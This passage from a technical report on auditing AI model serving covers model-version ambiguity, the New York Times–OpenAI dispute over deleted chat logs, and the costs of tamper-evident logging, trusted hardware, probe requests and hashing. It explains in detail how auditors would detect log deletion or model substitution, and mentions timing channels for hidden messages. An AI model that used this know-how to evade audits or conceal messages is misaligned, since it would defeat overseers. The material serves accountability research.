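These tests compare a gateway's answers with what the official service would probably have produced, not with a record of the same requests. If a gateway buys its answers from the model's vendor, checking the vendor's log could resolve many of the cases that the classifiers leave undecided.

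### When a provider doesn't identify the version it served

Even the vendor's log may not identify the exact model. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* (2026) reviewed the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies. To connect a published safety test to a live service, an outsider would need to know exactly which version the developer tested, which version answered a request, and which changes lead to new tests. None of the 13 companies documented all three.

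The paper also reports small experiments in which the answers varied between hosts of the same DeepSeek model, between languages and over 30 days. The researchers could not determine the cause, because nothing public tied the live service to a particular tested version. A change might be an ordinary update, a different safety filter or a substitution the company wants to hide.

*Silent Updates* (2026), a review of nine providers, found that seven published quantitative safety results and six compared successive versions. But a provider can change a model while keeping its name. Google's cloud service, for example, offers model names that automatically switch to the latest stable version of Gemini.

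If a model name covers more than one version, an operator's log and a customer's receipt could match without identifying the version. In the running example, if "model-b" covered both the old and the new version, the operator would not need to rewrite the model field in any record, and a comparison with customers' receipts would find no mismatch. The field would be more useful if it contained a hash of the model's weights, as the signed promises in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* do, although the hash alone would not prove which model ran.

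### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in a federal court in New York, partly because ChatGPT, they say, reproduces their articles. The main evidence of how often it does so is OpenAI's log of users' conversations, and the publishers have no independent record to compare it with.

In January 2025 the publishers told the court that OpenAI was deleting some of these logs. Magistrate Judge Wang first refused to make the company keep everything, and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked to delete (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*). In May she ordered it to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on (quoted in MediaPost).

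OpenAI objected that it had kept tens of billions of conversations, so the small number it had deleted could not matter. According to a further court order of 16 May, *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), this argument assumes that the deleted conversations were no different from the ones OpenAI kept. Nobody can test that assumption once the logs are gone, and Facebook's missing users show why it matters. Suppose users delete 5% of their conversations, and those contain copied news text ten times as often as the rest. A sample of the retained conversations, however large, would then understate the overall rate by nearly a third.

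The two sides next disagreed about which conversations OpenAI should hand over. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that the publishers asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search that sample itself and supply only the conversations involving the publishers' work. It argued in a court filing that, by the publishers' own account, no more than 0.006% of the sample, or 1,200 conversations, could support their claim, and that producing the rest would needlessly expose users' private chats (OpenAI, 2025).

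Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, with users' identities removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. They reasoned that the other conversations could also be relevant to OpenAI's defence and that the safeguards protected users well enough. Having all 20 million conversations also lets the publishers search for relevant ones themselves and calculate how common they are, instead of depending on OpenAI's search to find every one. An auditor would gain the same advantage from an unfiltered sample.

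In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They allege that it kept deleting logs despite the orders and replaced more than 1 million of the requested conversations with others (New York Daily News, *Newspapers seek sanctions over allegations OpenAI deleted key evidence*). In their motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026), they also accuse OpenAI of misdescribing collections of logs that it had already anonymised and could search, and say they accepted the sample of 20 million as a result. They say they learned that OpenAI could run such searches only when they questioned one of its employees a second time (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times*, 2026).

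Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, reported on 14 August that OpenAI denies breaking the preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search. The court does not appear to have ruled on the sanctions motion since. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported on 2 November that the publishers were still awaiting a summary judgment ruling, which could decide the central copyright questions without a trial. The dispute therefore establishes that OpenAI deleted some logs and kept tens of billions of others, but not that it withheld or replaced any to hide evidence.

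If the replaced conversations belonged to the sample of 20 million, they made up at least 5% of it. Counting the conversations would not reveal the replacement. OpenAI could have given the publishers a hash of every selected conversation on the day it drew the sample. Both sides could then have checked, without relying on an employee's testimony, whether OpenAI delivered the conversations it had selected.

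## Measured costs to the serving system

Hashes of the 20 million ChatGPT conversations would take up only 640 megabytes, so OpenAI could have made that sample checkable with very little storage. Other methods need more storage or computing, or delay each answer. Customers mostly notice only the work a service must finish before it answers.

### Work before the answer and work after it

The prototype in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, running four threads on an Apple M4 Pro, handled 27,193 requests a second when it responded before each record reached the disk, and about 242 when it waited for the disk. Adding threads did not help, because a single lock keeps the records in order and each write must finish before the next one starts. The median wait rose from about 4 milliseconds with one thread to 16 with four and 32 with eight.

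The service in the running example handles about 22 requests a second in its busiest hour, so it would have time to wait for the disk. A service with a billion requests a day would average about 11,600 a second, and would have to split its log or write many records at once.

Hashing takes much less time. *Agent Flight Recorder* took a median of 48 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20 for an ordinary log. About one event in a hundred took 30 milliseconds, because every hundredth event closed a batch, and the program then built the Merkle tree and signed the transaction that publishes its root. A live system could do most of that work in the background.

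TokenProv, the token-billing system, has to do more work before the answer is returned. Du and colleagues measured 54 to 66 milliseconds of this work for a request with eight model calls, which took about 19 seconds in total on the smallest model. Throughput was between 94.4% and 107.4% of the unprotected system's. Record-keeping can't have made the service faster, so much of that range is probably noise from shared GPUs. One model's requests took 8.8% longer on average, and 42.7% longer in the worst of three rounds.

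Du and colleagues also tested cryptographic proofs of the billing arithmetic. When the provider generated the proofs for an eight-call request immediately, the protocol's work before the answer took 1.20 seconds. This fell to 8.65 milliseconds when the provider postponed the proofs until an audit. The total work hardly changed (1.32 seconds against 1.34), so postponement saves computing only if the auditor requests only some of the proofs. When the auditor checked a tenth of the calls, the work averaged 124 milliseconds per request.

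*IMMACULATE* also requires proofs only for audited answers. Saving and committing to the model's scores reduced throughput by 0.3% to 1.0% on four models. Each proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as generating the answer did. The paper calls this overhead negligible because it assumes that auditors check fewer than one request in 100,000.

The running example is too small for that assumption to hold. Its requests take 7.2 seconds each, so one proof would take at least 48 minutes and 3,000 proofs at least 2,400 machine-hours, compared with the 2,000 accelerator-hours the service needs to answer all of the day's requests. The proofs run on ordinary processors, which are cheaper than accelerators, but the total would still be expensive. For a service with a billion requests a day, the same 3,000 proofs would add about 0.1% to its machine time. An auditor who only wants to know whether its probes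 are in the log doesn't need these proofs.

The slowdown can also depend on how many requests the model processes at once. The commitments in Liu's design added 18.5% to the running time with one request at a time, but at most 2.1% with 32 together.

### What trusted hardware costs

In some designs, the operator runs its logging software, or the model itself, on trusted hardware such as an enclave, which encrypts data in use. *IMMACULATE* puts the overhead at about 20% on Nvidia's H100, citing *PipeLLM* (2024). *PipeLLM* presents a way to reduce the overhead of Nvidia's confidential computing, so the 20% probably describes an optimised system rather than the hardware as sold.

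*The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that a newer chip, the Nvidia B300, multiplies matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed in confidential mode. But text generation slowed by 13% to 22% for ordinary models, and serving slowed by up to 25% for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. The paper attributes all of the slowdown to the link between the protected virtual machine and the GPU, where transfers that would normally overlap have to run one at a time.

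*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that changes to software and configuration remove most of the performance loss from confidential computing. On the older H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable gap in throughput between protected and unprotected inference, but the larger of two models reached its limit at fewer simultaneous requests with protection than without it.

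In the running example, a 13% loss would raise the day's work from 2,000 accelerator-hours to about 2,300. A 22% loss would raise it to about 2,560, more than the 2,400 that 100 accelerators can supply. Protecting only the key that signs receipts adds far less overhead. In Du and colleagues' test on a laptop, it added 0.23 milliseconds per receipt, but the program that decided what to put in the receipt still ran outside the protected area.

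### Reading counters and profiling kernels

Rahman and Tajdari used nine counters to recognise training, and reading these counters once a second caused no measurable slowdown. By contrast, they report that WAVE, which identifies AI workloads by profiling kernels (the small programs that a GPU runs one after another), adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. At that rate, a one-minute job would take between 13 and 54 minutes.

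WAVE relies on Nvidia's Nsight Compute, a developer tool. *KEET* (2026) explains that this tool runs each kernel several times to collect different measurements, which makes profiling slow. Other profilers are faster. The one in *Herschel* (2026), which records GPU activity on live services when an engineer requests it, delayed the first token by less than 0.5% and each later token by less than 7%. An auditor could use a similar profiler for short inspections without slowing the service much, but it would run on the operator's machines and so would need protection from the operator.

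The timing tests that Monfared and colleagues propose for untrusted machines slow the service if they run continuously, because they use the same processors and memory as the model. Their memory test leaves less GPU memory for customers' requests.

### The published figures side by side

The figures in this table come from different machines and measure different things, so they do not rank the systems.

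| System | Hardware | Workload | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, without waiting for the disk | Apple M4 Pro, four threads | 2,048-byte prompts, no AI model | 0.14 ms median delay; 27,193 requests a second |
| The same prototype, waiting for the disk | Same | Same | 16 ms median delay; about 242 requests a second |
| *Agent Flight Recorder* | Apple M-series computer | 10,000 artificial events | 48 µs median delay, 30 ms at the 99th percentile; 512 bytes per event |
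| TokenProv (Du and colleagues) | Nvidia B300, one GPU per model | Eight-call requests to models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters | 94.4% to 107.4% of baseline throughput; 54 to 66 ms and about 140 KiB of evidence per request |
| *IMMACULATE* | Two Nvidia RTX 6000 Pro GPUs | Questions to four open-weight models | 0.3% to 1.0% of throughput; about 1 KB per token (estimate for the largest open models) |
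| Liu | One serving system | Small open-weight models | 18.5% extra time for single requests, at most 2.1% for batches of 32; 224 bytes per request |
| Outside ledger (Dai and colleagues) | Isolated test environment | Programming tasks by AI agents | 1.08 times the size of the records needed; 2.78 times as stored |
| Traffic hashing (Cankaya and colleagues) | 100,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs (calculation only) | 2,000 tokens a second per GPU, one hash per token | 200 PB of hashes and 1,260 PB of plain text a year |
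| Hardware counters (Rahman and Tajdari) | Nine Nvidia GPU models | One reading a second | No measurable slowdown |
| Kernel profiling in WAVE, as reported by Rahman and Tajdari | Nvidia GPUs | Language models answering requests | 1,200% to 5,300% extra running time |
| Confidential mode (*The Serialized Bridge*) | Nvidia B300 | Language models generating text | 13% to 22% of speed, up to 25% for mixture-of-experts models |

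Two of the storage figures are higher than they need to be. Dai and colleagues' ledger grew to 2.78 times the size of the records because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step, and the ledger kept every version. Cankaya and colleagues deliberately assumed the least efficient case, in which each token is sent in its own network packet with about 200 bytes of formatting. Even so, they estimate the disks for a year of plain text would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Packing several tokens together, compressing the data and hashing packets in groups could reduce the storage by several orders of magnitude.

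The traffic-hashing device would also delay answers slightly, because it holds packets and releases them on a fixed schedule so that nobody can hide messages in their timing. The paper allows 10 to 100 milliseconds for this delay.

### A day's budget for the running example

Suppose each of the 1,000,000 daily requests produces an answer of 1,000 tokens, and a token averages four bytes of text.

| Item | Amount per day |
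|---|---|
| 3,000 probe requests | 3 million tokens, or 0.3% of traffic; 6 accelerator-hours |
| One hash per request, sent to the auditor | 32 MB |
| Tamper-evident event records, at 512 bytes each | 512 MB |
| Full text of all answers, sent to the auditor | About 4 GB |
| Traffic hashing, one hash per token | 32 GB of hashes and 200 GB of formatted text |
| Traffic hashing, one hash per 100 tokens | 320 MB of hashes and 200 GB of formatted text |
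| Saved model data for *IMMACULATE*, at 1 KB per token | About 1 TB |

The probes cost little, and the auditor pays for them as any customer would. The operator pays to store the terabyte of model data saved each day. A 28-terabyte disk, which would hold four weeks of this data, costs about €500 at the price Cankaya and colleagues use.

Network traffic is hardly a constraint either, since sending the auditor the full text of every answer would take less than 50 kilobytes a second on average. An operator therefore can't reasonably refuse to stream full records because of bandwidth, though it can usually do so to protect customers' privacy.

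### Trading cost against detection

The next table shows what different batch sizes would cost in the running example, using the blockchain fees projected in *Agent Flight Recorder*. The cheaper option is a secondary network that settles its transactions on Ethereum, a large public blockchain.

| Records per batch | Time to fill a batch | Old-model records in a batch, on average | Secondary network, per day | Ethereum itself, per day |
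|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 seconds | 0.01 | $230 | $688,500 |
| 100 | 8.6 seconds | 0.1 | $23 | $68,850 |
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 1 | $2.30 | $6,885 |

These fees depend on the price of the currency and how busy the network is. A blockchain also may not accept entries every 0.9 seconds. An operator that sends its commitments directly to an agreed auditor avoids the fees. With batches of 100, it would send 10,000 roots a day, a total of 320 kilobytes.

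Writing records frequently also increases the load on the machine itself. When designing Nitro, their logger for Linux computers, Zhao and colleagues simulated 1,764 combinations of buffer size and writing interval. Very short intervals lost fewer records but used more processor time, while long intervals or small buffers risked overflow. They chose to move records out of the first buffer every 200 milliseconds and out of the second buffer every 1,000 milliseconds. Good design can matter more than these settings, since an older tamper-evident logger added between 15.9% and 895.1% to the processor time of the programs it monitored.

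The number of probes is easier to adjust. If the operator deletes 0.1% of records at random every day, the auditor's options look like this:

| Probes per day | Share of traffic | Chance of detection in one day | Days for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.03% | 26% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | 3 |
| 3,000 | 0.3% | 95% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1% | Over 99.99% | 1 |

An auditor checking whether an operator routinely deletes records can save money by spreading 3,000 probes over ten days. If the operator deletes records on only one day, the auditor needs all 3,000 probes on that day.

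How long the provider keeps data limits how far back an auditor can look. *IMMACULATE* lets the provider delete the saved model data after a fixed time if nobody has asked for an audit. Keeping this data for a week would take 7 terabytes. Keeping it for six months would take about 183 terabytes, which is roughly €3,300 worth of disks without spare copies. The operator could keep the model data for a week and the ordinary records for much longer, as long as the auditor requests proofs within the week. A customer who complains in the second month could still prove that a record was missing, but not which model had answered.

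### The privacy cost

An auditor that receives full records holds a second copy of customers' conversations, which somebody could steal or a court could demand. Keeping the records longer prolongs that risk. Customers bear it, though they may not know that the auditor exists, and measurements of throughput and storage don't include it.

Sending hashes instead protects only text that is hard to guess, and Cankaya and colleagues worked out how much text is enough. A language model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so if each hash covers one token in a predictable wrapper, the auditor can hash all 200,000 possibilities and read the whole conversation by looking up the matches. A specialised chip that computes 200 trillion hashes a second could try about $5.2 \times 10^{20}$ in a month. If any token could follow any other, that would be enough to guess sequences of up to

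$$\log_{200{,}000}\left(5.2 \times 10^{20}\right) \approx 3.9 \text{ tokens}.$$

Real text is more predictable. If only 1,000 tokens could plausibly come next at each point, the same chip could guess sequences of nearly seven tokens. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest sending at least ten tokens together, or hashing 100 packets as a group. Larger groups also save storage, but the operator must then reproduce more text for each challenge, including text from requests the auditor didn't ask about. One hash in a serving log may cover a complete answer, so short answers such as "yes" remain easy to guess unless the operator mixes a secret random value into the hash.

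A log that hashes its text can still reveal other information. *Agent Flight Recorder*, for example, leaves the time of each event and the name of the tool readable. In a serving log, similar fields could show when a customer was active and how much it used the service. Even the number of requests may be a trade secret.

Checking the log exposes some of the text that encryption had hidden. *Agent Flight Recorder* derives each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so a court or regulator that obtains the batch key can decrypt every event in the batch. Batches of 100 events would then expose fewer customers than batches of 1,000.

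Probes also expose customers' records to the auditor when the operator holds the logs, because the auditor has to hide its requests for probe records among requests for other records. If it asks for nine ordinary records with every probe, checking 3,000 probes means obtaining 27,000 records of real customers. The auditor can reduce the harm by asking only for times, model versions, token counts and hashes, since it doesn't need the text to establish that a probe is missing.

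Customers may also have a right to have their data deleted, which seems to conflict with a log that nobody can change. One answer is to encrypt the text and later destroy the key. The hash stays in the log, but nobody can read the text it covers. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, the operator has to delete the key for the event and also destroy or replace the batch key, because anyone with the batch key can recreate the event's key. According to the paper, whether this satisfies the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining fields can still be linked to a person.
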